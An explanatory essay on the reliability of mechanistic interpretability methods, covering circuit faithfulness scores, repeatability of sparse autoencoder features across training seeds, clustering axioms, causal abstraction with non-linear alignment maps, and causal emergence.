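Source-level evaluation doesn't always give the higher score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared similar methods on a published IOI circuit and found that ablating edges gave substantially higher faithfulness than ablating whole nodes. With one version of the circuit, the median score was well over 100% of the full model's. This may be because some unselected edges work against the right answer. Removing them can raise a score based on the model's preference between two names, and that score has no upper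 limit, whereas accuracy can't exceed 1. So Bayat Makou and colleagues' recommendation to treat source-level scores as an upper bound is safe only for some measures.

### Different edges, same computation

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37% of the edges that either contained, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band. Most of the variation between circuits therefore had nothing to do with frequency, and the low overlap between bands doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

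Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for different mechanisms by running each circuit on the other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, average accuracy was 0.88 on a circuit's own band and 0.86 on the others. They also started from the universal core, added a band's remaining edges and measured the gain:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on the edges' own band

In Pythia-1.4B the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, for an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70M. The same number of random edges added almost nothing.

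The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but its numbers don't fit this description. In every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire difference between the universal core and the full circuit, yet the paper says elsewhere that edges unique to one condition contribute negligibly. The test apparently added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including many shared with other bands. If so, the test is good evidence that whole circuits work across bands, but weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

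In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer ones, a difference the averages don't show. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges.

Other results support the view that the bands share a mechanism. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuits. In those models, patching the internal state at the final position from one band's run into another's changed the answer to the source's target at least 94% of the time, and this worked almost exactly as well as patching within a band.

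Three extractions from the same band, each using a fresh sample of words, also produced different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three. Yet across all five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample's test data was between 0.99 and 1.02 times its accuracy on its own. When a network has redundant paths, small differences in the data can determine which of them the algorithm keeps.

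A test that never detects a difference would have given the same results, so they tried theirs on a case where the mechanisms do differ. They trained ten tiny transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. Under one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads in the upper three layers damaged only the copying and ablating the MLP blocks there damaged only the recall, so the two rules relied on separate mechanisms. The same procedure then found a clear difference. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, compared with 21% for different rules, and transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06.

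A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement found transfer efficiencies between 0.94 and 0.99. The size difference did not reappear, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, so both seem specific to the copying task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues list several limits. They studied one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation in the input. They extracted only three circuits per condition, because extracting all 75 took about 736 hours of GPU time. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without the transfer test detecting it. They didn't look for specialisation among features inside a component. The positive control used small models built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that the method would find competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model.

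### Which of these results contradict each other?

The results for components and neurons are compatible. Suppose an MLP block helps with every addition problem, but uses some neurons for 17 + 25 and others for 48 + 31. The block will appear in every example's circuit even if no single neuron does. If the block also has neurons for science questions, ablating it will hurt both tasks, while ablating the addition neurons will hurt only addition. If many tasks share the same blocks, one would therefore expect the observed high reuse and low specificity of components, and the reverse for neurons.

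That compatibility is weaker than interventional agreement, because the experiments at the two levels removed different things. A matched test would ablate every neuron in a block except those in the neuron circuit for addition. If the model could no longer add, the neuron circuit would have left out something the block does, and the component circuit's larger claim would be safer. Li and Subramani's ablations don't include this test.

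Source-level and edge-level scores also measure different things. In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core scores about 0.97 at the source level and 0.12 at the edge level. Both scores are correct, because the core's components are nearly sufficient if they keep all their outgoing edges, but its edges are not sufficient on their own. The scores conflict only if someone uses the source-level score to support a claim about the edges.

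The clearest conflicts are between explanations at the same level. For the same task, the component circuits selected by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap (shared units divided by all units in either) of 0.23, and their neuron circuits had an overlap of 0.16. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so by this measure, changing the method altered a component circuit more than changing the task did. If each method's circuit is supposed to be the unique set of components behind a behaviour, at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, three ACDC circuits that share a quarter of their edges perform equally well, so each can be a sufficient set of edges, but they can't all be the unique one.

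## When is a boundary between units stable?

Someone who extracts a circuit several times may get different edges each time, even if the circuits all perform equally well. The boundary between what is in the circuit and what is outside it has then moved, although the network is the same. Boundaries can also change with the scale of the analysis or with the input, so there are three kinds of stability to keep apart:

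- Persistence: the boundary lasts over a wide range of scales, which is what saliency measures.
- Repeatability: the boundary returns when someone repeats the analysis with a different random seed or a fresh sample.
- Robustness: the boundary stays in place when the input changes slightly.

A boundary can be stable in one sense but not in others. For example, most clustering algorithms return the same tree every time they run on the same data, but in some of those trees, moving a single data point slightly removes a boundary that had persisted across a wide range of scales.

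### Kleinberg's theorem

A clustering method takes the distances between some elements and returns groups. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered three properties that one might want from a method that returns a single partition. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, define them as follows:

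- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
- Richness: every partition of the elements is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the partition doesn't change.

Kleinberg proved that no method has all three properties. A short argument shows why. By richness, some distances d₁ put all the elements in one group, and other distances d₂ divide them into two. Multiplying d₂ by a small enough positive number makes every distance smaller than the smallest distance in d₁, and by scale invariance the result is still two groups. But going from d₁ to these new distances only shrinks distances within a single group, so by consistency the result must be one group, a contradiction.

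A common way to get a single partition is to build a tree and cut it, but each simple rule for where to cut violates one of the properties. Cutting at a fixed height violates scale invariance, and always cutting the tree into k groups violates richness. Cutting at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency, because moving one group further away raises the cutting height, which may merge two other groups.

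Returning the whole tree avoids the problem. In *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, Carlsson and Mémoli (2010) proved that single linkage is the only hierarchical method that satisfies their axioms, and that it is stable. Single linkage repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. Under their main axiom, a map from one data set to another that never increases the distance between any two elements must also never increase the height at which they merge.

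*An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024) objects that these axioms don't match Kleinberg's very closely, so it isn't clear that the result escapes his theorem. Kuroda and colleagues therefore stayed closer to the original properties. In their version of consistency, any partition that appears somewhere in the tree must still appear after its groups become tighter and move further apart. New subgroups may form inside a group, which a single partition couldn't show without losing the group. Single linkage satisfies these axioms if it merges tied groups all at once, but complete, average and Ward linkage don't.

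With these axioms, single linkage is no longer the only valid method. There are infinitely many, and some contradict each other so badly that no tree-building method could include all the groups of both. They do agree on groups that are far enough from everything else. For each valid method there is a threshold η, which may depend on the size of the group, such that the tree includes every group with

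(largest distance inside the group) / (smallest distance from the group to anything outside) < η

For the points 0, 1, 5 and 6, the ratio for {0, 1} is 1/4, because its two points are 1 apart and the nearest outside point is 4 away. A low ratio also makes a group robust to small changes in the points' positions. Here, each of the four points could move by any amount less than 0.75, and the distance inside {0, 1} would still be smaller than the distance to the nearest outside point.

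### Moving one point

Complete linkage differs from single linkage in one respect: it measures the distance between two groups by their farthest members. Take points at 0, 1 and 2, and move the middle one from 0.99 to 1.01. The height at which it joins the point at 0 is:

| Method | Middle point at 0.99 | Middle point at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Complete linkage | 0.99 | 2 |

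When the middle point is at 0.99, it is closer to the point at 0, so single and complete linkage both merge those two first. When it is at 1.01, it is closer to the point at 2, so both methods merge that pair first instead, at a height of 0.99. The point at 0 then joins the pair at a height of 1.01 under single linkage, which uses the distance to the nearer member, or 2 under complete linkage, which uses the distance to the farther member.

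Single linkage never makes such jumps. Each path between two elements has a largest step, and single linkage merges the elements at the smallest of these heights. For example, the path from 0 to 6 through 1 and 5 has steps of 1, 4 and 1, so 0 and 6 merge at height 4. If no distance changes by more than ε, the largest step on any path changes by at most ε, and so does the merge height.

Under single linkage, therefore, a group that persists over a range of heights wider than 2ε will survive any change that alters no distance by more than ε. Complete linkage gives no such guarantee. With the middle point at 1.01, the pair {1.01, 2} persists from height 0.99 to height 2, about half the tree, but moving the middle point down by 0.02 removes it.

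The drawback of this stability is chaining. When the data are 0, 1, 5 and 6, single linkage merges 1 and 5 at a height of 4. If points are added at 2, 3 and 4, everything merges at a height of 1, including 0 and 6, which are 6 apart. Single linkage is therefore robust to small movements of the points but not to new points in the gap. Complete linkage doesn't chain, because a group that forms at height h never contains two members more than h apart.

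Chaining also affects comparisons between SAE dictionaries. SAE stitching follows every link above a similarity threshold, so all 15 latents in the coloured-shapes example ended up in one group.

### Training again with another seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Early checks suggested that training was repeatable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and Leask and colleagues matched 94% of latents between two GPT-2 SAEs of the same size.

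Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximise average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average Pythia SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had labels that predicted their activity well, so a single training run probably misses features researchers would find meaningful.

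Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference from earlier results to larger dictionaries and a different SAE design. They used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, while the earlier work used ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activation. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that when a much smaller SAE, with 15 latents, was retrained on five seeds, 93.3% of the latents matched on average.

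Larger dictionaries are not always less repeatable, however. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, scored each latent by the share of other runs that contained a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. These are the percentages of stable and unstable latents in some of their TopK SAEs:

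| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% stable, 22% unstable | 36%, 16% | 39%, 9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51%, 6% | 57%, 10% | 32%, 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68%, 0.5% | 63%, 0.8% | 51%, 2% |

In the GPT-2 layer, repeatability improves as the dictionary gets larger. In the Gemma layer it gets worse, and in the Pythia layer it falls sharply at the largest size. Researchers therefore can't predict repeatability from dictionary size alone and have to measure it for the layer they are studying.

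How to measure it is less settled. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report a consistency score, and propose this one:

score = average over the best one-to-one pairs of |cosine between the two directions|

The score is an average, so it doesn't show how many latents pass a given threshold. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the score is 0.8, but only half the latents pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair has a cosine of 0.8, the score is the same and all of them pass. Song and colleagues report a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. The average cosine was 0.96 in the group of latents that fire most often and 0.51 in the group that fire least often. They also had a language model compare the labels of paired latents on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged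 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

Results differ on which SAE design is more repeatable. Song and colleagues got the best scores from TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, even at similar reconstruction quality. With about 86% of the variance explained, 76% of ReLU latents were stable, compared with 62% of TopK latents. The difference may be partly because Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs contained many rarely active latents, which lower an average score. Song and colleagues also tuned each design to maximise the score.

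Latents can be accurate even when their repeatability across training runs is low. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data that had 80 true features. The learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true ones, but only 0.77 with each other across runs. Because there were twice as many latents as features, several latents could closely match the same feature, and different runs learned different latents.

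Gerasimov and colleagues propose another reason good latents might not recur. Suppose a network uses a four-dimensional subspace, and one SAE describes it with four perpendicular directions. Another SAE could describe the same subspace with four different perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 to all of the first four. None would count as a match, even though removing the subspace from the activations would have exactly the same effect in both cases. Only the boundary around the whole group is repeatable, so a coarse description would survive retraining when a fine one would not.

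To test this, they found the main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run and checked how well those directions captured the unstable latents of another. The directions did almost as well as the other run's own main directions. But the unstable latents have an effective dimension of around 450 to 500 in a 768-dimensional space. Even two random 450-dimensional subspaces of that space would each capture about 59% of the other on average. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove that it accounts for every unstable latent.

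Unstable latents also seem to matter less to the network. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

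Training on different text is a harder test of repeatability than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues ran this test with their embedding models. When they compared pairs of SAEs of equal size, between 26% and 59% of directions recurred. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, no more than 15% recurred.

### Making a phrase more specific

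A trained dictionary is robust if the same latents stay active when the input changes in a way that shouldn't affect them. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect "yellow shovel" to activate the latents for "shovel" and some more for "yellow".

They put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and then added up to five adjectives before each noun, one at a time. At every step they recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. The measure is

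lost share = (latents active for the bare noun but not for the longer phrase) / (latents active for the bare noun)

If "shovel" activates 50 latents and 30 of them are still active in "yellow shovel", the lost share is 40%. Across models and layers, this share was typically between 20% and 60%. It grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network.

This breaks the expectation that adding detail to a phrase only adds active latents. It also resembles a failure of non-creation, except that the input becomes coarser rather than the explanation. Shortening "yellow shovel" to "shovel" removes information, yet latents that were inactive before become active.

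The expectation wasn't unreasonable. When Bolik and colleagues generated artificial activations by adding known features together, sufficiently wide SAEs came close to meeting it. (TopK SAEs can't meet it even in principle, because any newly active latent has to displace another.)

They then used the same SAE to look for the lost latents in earlier layers. In the middle of the network, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at some earlier point, usually on the noun. Of these, about 80% were close to zero on the noun at the layer where they disappeared, and few were strongly negative. Most had therefore faded without anything in the activation pushing strongly against them. A measure that only counts latents as on or off does not distinguish a latent that has just dropped below its threshold from one that the network actively suppresses.

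Neither of two obvious explanations for the lost latents seems sufficient. Latent directions overlap, so adding "yellow" could disturb the measurement of nearby latents, but Bolik and colleagues judge the losses too large and too structured for this to explain them. Feature absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one, could also cause losses. But Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, should then lose noticeably fewer latents, and they showed broadly the same trends.

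Some of the loss may come from latents that correctly track the previous word. Attention heads can add information about the previous token to each position, as the first head in the induction circuit does. A latent for "the previous word was 'a'" should be active on "shovel" in "a shovel" and inactive on it in "a yellow shovel". Comparing "a shovel" with "the shovel" would show how many latents change when the previous word changes without making the description more specific. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the 20–60% reflects instability in the representation of the noun.

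A monitoring alarm attached to a latent that is active on a bare noun may not go off when a user describes the same object in more detail, even if the latent appears in every training run.

### Is a long-lived boundary more real?

Witkin's preference for intervals that persisted over many scales makes sense here, because a boundary that exists at only one setting of λ may reflect the analyst's choice of λ. A boundary that survives a wide range of settings doesn't depend on that choice, and under single linkage it is also robust to small errors in the distances. Peng and colleagues found that latents active on more inputs are more likely to persist, as they would expect if larger dictionaries kept the network's most common features and added rarer ones.

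However, a group's persistence may come from the clustering method. Two valid methods can disagree about whether a group exists, so persistence in one tree is no evidence that the group would appear in another. Single linkage is unique only under particular axioms, so its uniqueness doesn't settle which tree to trust. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (2012) makes this criticism of an older result by Jardine and Sibson, which showed that single linkage was the only method to satisfy a list of properties. One of those properties was in effect a criterion that only single linkage optimises.

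In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) trained an SAE in seven cycles, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. The final set was the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles. But at the start of each cycle, they copied the encoder directions of the selected latents into the new SAE and froze them. The latents still had to meet the selection criterion each time, so their survival is some evidence that they are useful, but not that independent training would find them again.

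A shared starting point can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this is why other researchers could match latents between neighbouring layers so well. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), latents at the same position in SAEs trained with two different seeds had an average cosine of 0.93, and over 99% of latents had their best match at their own position. Independent training would order the latents differently each time, so both runs almost certainly started from the same dictionary.

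Even fully independent runs share a training objective that rewards absorption whatever the seed. An absorbed latent could therefore appear in every run with the same gaps.

Training SAEs on a network that has learned nothing can show which results come from the method alone. Gerasimov and colleagues did this using a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, although many of the remaining latents still got labels that predicted their activity well. The stable latents in the trained model therefore depend on something it learned, not just on how the SAE was trained. The control doesn't show that the SAE divided what the model learned in the right places, because biases such as absorption need structure to act on and would also be absent from a random network.

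## Can consistent explanations be wrong, and inconsistent ones right?

Networks with random weights are a useful control for SAEs, but they raise a problem for causal abstraction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) matched an algorithm to randomly initialised language models with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. An explanation can therefore agree with a network under intervention while describing nothing the network has learned. Correct explanations can also be inconsistent with each other, because they may divide a network into parts that don't nest.

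### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Before matching activations to an algorithm's variables, researchers can redescribe them with an alignment map, usually a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction allows any map that loses no information. Sutter and colleagues proved that if every information-preserving map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

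- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of text strings is.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

For example, suppose a network correctly adds two digits. A contrived algorithm for the same task computes whether the first digit is odd, then checks this variable against the digit. If they agree, it outputs the sum, and otherwise it outputs 0. The algorithm is always right on ordinary inputs, but replacing the variable's value with its value from another input can make it output 0.

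The map gives each activation vector two labels, one for whether the first digit is odd and one that identifies the whole input. For 3 + 4, the labels are "odd" and "3, 4". Patching the first label from 2 + 5 gives "even" and "3, 4", a combination that no input produces. The map can therefore assign this combination to any unused activation vector, including one for which the network outputs 0. Once the map covers every combination, the network and the algorithm agree on every swap because the map works as a lookup table, even if the network never uses the difference between odd and even.

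Sutter and colleagues tested networks on a version of the task in which a network checks whether two pairs of objects match. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer, which seemed to show where the network handles the algorithm's variables. With non-linear maps, there was no such drop. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights.

They also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification (IOI), using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task, and perfectly with untrained models of every size. These models don't meet the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases that the theorem covers.

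The scores come from held-out data, so the maps had not simply memorised their training examples. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training.

### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In Pythia-410M, a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on IOI during training, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout. The linear map therefore seems more informative, though Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify this intuition formally. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant feature linearly. Some small recurrent networks don't, so allowing only linear maps could mean rejecting a correct explanation of them.

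Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to an older objection by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that naive theories of computation made it trivial for a physical system to implement an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the two agree, but they think a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. For example, a child who compares two pairs of shapes by checking each pair for a match should still succeed when arrows replace some of the shapes. A lookup table gives no reason to expect this. Their requirement would expose failures like the low accuracy on unseen names.

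*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the maps doesn't completely solve the problem. It uses an absurd rule under which sentences about men take singular verbs and sentences about women take plural ones. Suppose a model chooses verbs by a coordinate n, where −1 leads to "is" and +1 to "are". Another coordinate, g, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb.

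We can rewrite the two coordinates linearly as u = g and w = n − g, and treat u as the variable in the absurd rule. "The man next to the counter" has g = −1 and n = −1, so u = −1 and w = 0. Patching in u = 1 from a sentence about a woman and translating back gives g = 1 and n = w + u = 1, so the model now prefers "are". The map has connected two directions that are unrelated in the model's computation.

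The paper proves that such "parasite features" exist for linear maps whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They also exist for rotations under stricter conditions. In practice, maps only slightly more flexible than rotations were enough to find the gender rule in Pythia-1B.

A more worrying case involves a variable that researchers had thought plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent whether the units digits produce a carry. If it does, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map found a two-dimensional subspace where such patches worked well. Yet removing that subspace lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random two-dimensional subspaces.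 The same kind of map could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10.

The model may still use the subspace, since other components could compensate for its loss and keep the drop small. But the small drop does show why successful patching isn't enough. Patching tests whether the proposed variable can control the output, but not whether the model needs it, which ablation tests.

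### Many perfect explanations at one level

One network can have many perfect explanations, even without rotations or other redescriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

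They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. Of all the possible subgraphs, 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could carry it out. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each.

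Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same strategy but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm.

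XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so it can rule out few explanations. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, but going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further. A richer task doesn't necessarily make the explanation unique. In a network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a language model, so the number of valid ones is unknown.

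*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives two reasons why several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Sometimes the data don't distinguish between the candidates, and a stricter limit on what counts as an explanation can help. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, like the two units in a OR b. Choosing the simplest explanation would then hide one of them, and the remedy is more targeted interventions.

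Having thousands of equally good fine explanations also makes agreement between levels weaker evidence. A researcher who starts with a coarse explanation can probably find a fine one among them that fits it. The agreement is evidence only if the researcher chose each explanation without looking at the other.

### Nested groups from random data

Nesting is even easier to get. Merging groups one pair at a time always produces nested levels, even if each pair is chosen at random. Ten elements can merge into one group in 2,571,912,000 different sequences, and every sequence produces nested levels.

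Nesting between independently chosen partitions is much less likely. Suppose one researcher divides 16 neurons into eight pairs, and another divides them at random into two groups of eight. Only 35 of the 6,435 possible ways to make the second division keep every pair together. The chance of nesting is about 0.5%, so finding it would need an explanation. Merging methods always produce nesting, and so do Tree SAEs, because their gates impose it.

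The paper on dead salmons takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time showed apparent responses in some brain regions because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Running an entire analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism exposes errors of this kind. In a clustering study, nested groups would appear in random data as well as real data, so the comparison has to use something that could differ, such as how long the groups persist.

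### Groupings that cross

Suppose a model has four attention heads, with A and B in layer 1 and C and D in layer 2. A and C help the model choose names, while B and D help it place punctuation. Grouping the heads by layer gives {A, B} and {C, D}, and grouping them by function gives {A, C} and {B, D}. Neither grouping refines the other. Both refinement errors from the segmentation literature are 0.5, which is worse than the average of 0.33 for a random division into pairs.

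Both groupings can still be right. Suppose A and C each add 2 to the model's score on names, B and D each add 3 to its score on punctuation, and these effects add together. The first researcher predicts that ablating layer 1 will lower the score on names by 2 and the score on punctuation by 3. The second predicts that ablating the name heads will lower the score on names by 4 and leave the score on punctuation unchanged. The two predictions are about different interventions, so they can't conflict.

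The two groupings can't both be levels of one tree, but they both belong to the lattice of partitions. In this lattice, any two partitions have a coarsest partition that refines them both, here the four single heads, and a finest partition that they both refine, here one group of four. The second partition determines which interventions both researchers can describe. Here the only one is ablating all four heads, for which both should predict a loss of 4 on names and 6 on punctuation. Agreement on one ablation is weak evidence, so it is better to check each grouping against a model of the single heads.

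### Is any decomposition privileged?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers often tacitly assume a network has "One True Decomposition". Feature splitting looks like a defect only on this assumption. If no set of features is uniquely correct, we should not be surprised that different dictionary sizes give different sets. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. That judgement may depend on whether the aim is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

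Much of their case comes from the life sciences, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any level as the real one. This example supports having many levels, but those levels still fit a tree, since cells lie inside organs and organs inside organisms. The case for crossing groupings rests on explanatory pluralism, which holds that understanding a system often takes several models that cut across each other. The four heads show that this is possible, but not how often it happens in real networks, and some failures of nesting will still be mistakes.

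Hu and colleagues are more open to evidence against a level of explanation. They suggest looking for what stays the same when the training run, model size or task changes, and then reconsidering the choice of unit. A level that seemed natural may turn out to describe details of one implementation.

They also give an example from neuroscience in which the results of intervening on small and large units seem to conflict. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. As with a OR b, both results are correct, because either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

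### Causal emergence

According to the theory of causal emergence, introduced by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi in 2013, coarse explanations can even contain causal information that fine ones lack. The theory uses a measure called effective information. To calculate it, researchers set a system to each of its possible states equally often and measure how many bits of information the next state gives about the state that was set. Causal emergence is defined as a coarse description having more effective information than the fine one.

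For example, let a system have four states. States 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. If each state is set a quarter of the time, the next state is 1 with probability ¾ and 4 with probability ¼. The effective information is

−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits

We can merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state P and call the remaining state Q. P leads to P and Q leads to Q, so setting the system to each state half the time gives 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher because it ignores distinctions that make no difference to what happens next.

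Coarsening doesn't always help. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) describes a network of logic gates that has 1.15 bits of effective information. Merging its states in one way raises the effective information to 1.55 bits, and merging them in another way lowers it to 0.18.

There is a serious problem with reading the gain as new causal information. The coarse description scores higher because the measure averages over a different set of interventions. Setting P and Q equally often means setting state 4 half the time instead of a quarter of the time. With the same weights on the fine states, ⅙ for each of the first three and ½ for state 4, the fine description also scores exactly 1 bit. In general, merging states can't increase the information between one state and the next if the weights stay the same.

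The original theory also chooses the grouping that maximises effective information. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), critics objected that this allows a coarse description to misrepresent the fine system, because the theory doesn't penalise coarse dynamics that don't match the fine ones. Later versions require the coarse states to predict the fine states with a set accuracy. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), by one of the theory's originators, also criticises the original for relying on effective information and selecting a single best scale.

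*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, 2020) offers a different formal theory and distinguishes strong from weak emergence. In strong emergence, the fine level fully determines a coarse property, but that property has causal powers the fine level can't account for. In weak emergence, the coarse property is irreducible in practice but not in principle. The four-state example supports at most weak emergence. A coarse explanation can be the better summary, and a researcher may be right to prefer it, but everything it predicts also follows from the fine one, so the example gives no reason to abandon non-creation.

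### What a pluralist still has to accept

A pluralist can give up nesting and stable boundaries as general requirements, since the four heads violate both without anyone being wrong. But they must still require interventional agreement, because if two explanations predict different outputs for the same intervention on the same network, at most one prediction is right, however useful each explanation is for its own purpose. An appealing compromise would let explanations differ in their units as long as they make the same predictions for the same intervention, but it is hard to say when two interventions are the same.

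A coarse intervention may stand for several fine ones with different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of two cheap insurance plans, one with a 90% chance of paying a claim and the other with a 10% chance. The coarse intervention is buying "a cheap plan", without specifying which. If 80% of a company's cheap plans are the better kind, the average chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If only 20% of another company's are, it is 26%. Two analysts could report these different figures for the same coarse intervention and both be correct. Xia and Bareinboim solve this by treating a coarse intervention as a probability distribution over fine ones. Similarly, a prediction about ablating head B is incomplete until it specifies the kind of ablation.

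Another problem arises when two explanations use different variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare two models of the shapes task:

- The first model computes whether the first pair matches, computes whether the second pair matches, and compares the results.
- The second model computes whether the first pair matches, computes the final answer directly from all four shapes, and outputs that answer.

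An exact translation exists between the two models, because "second pair matches" is true whenever "first pair matches" and the final answer have the same value. But if only the second pair matches, the answer is false, and setting "first pair matches" to true changes it to true only in the first model. It stays false in the second model because the answer there doesn't depend on that variable.

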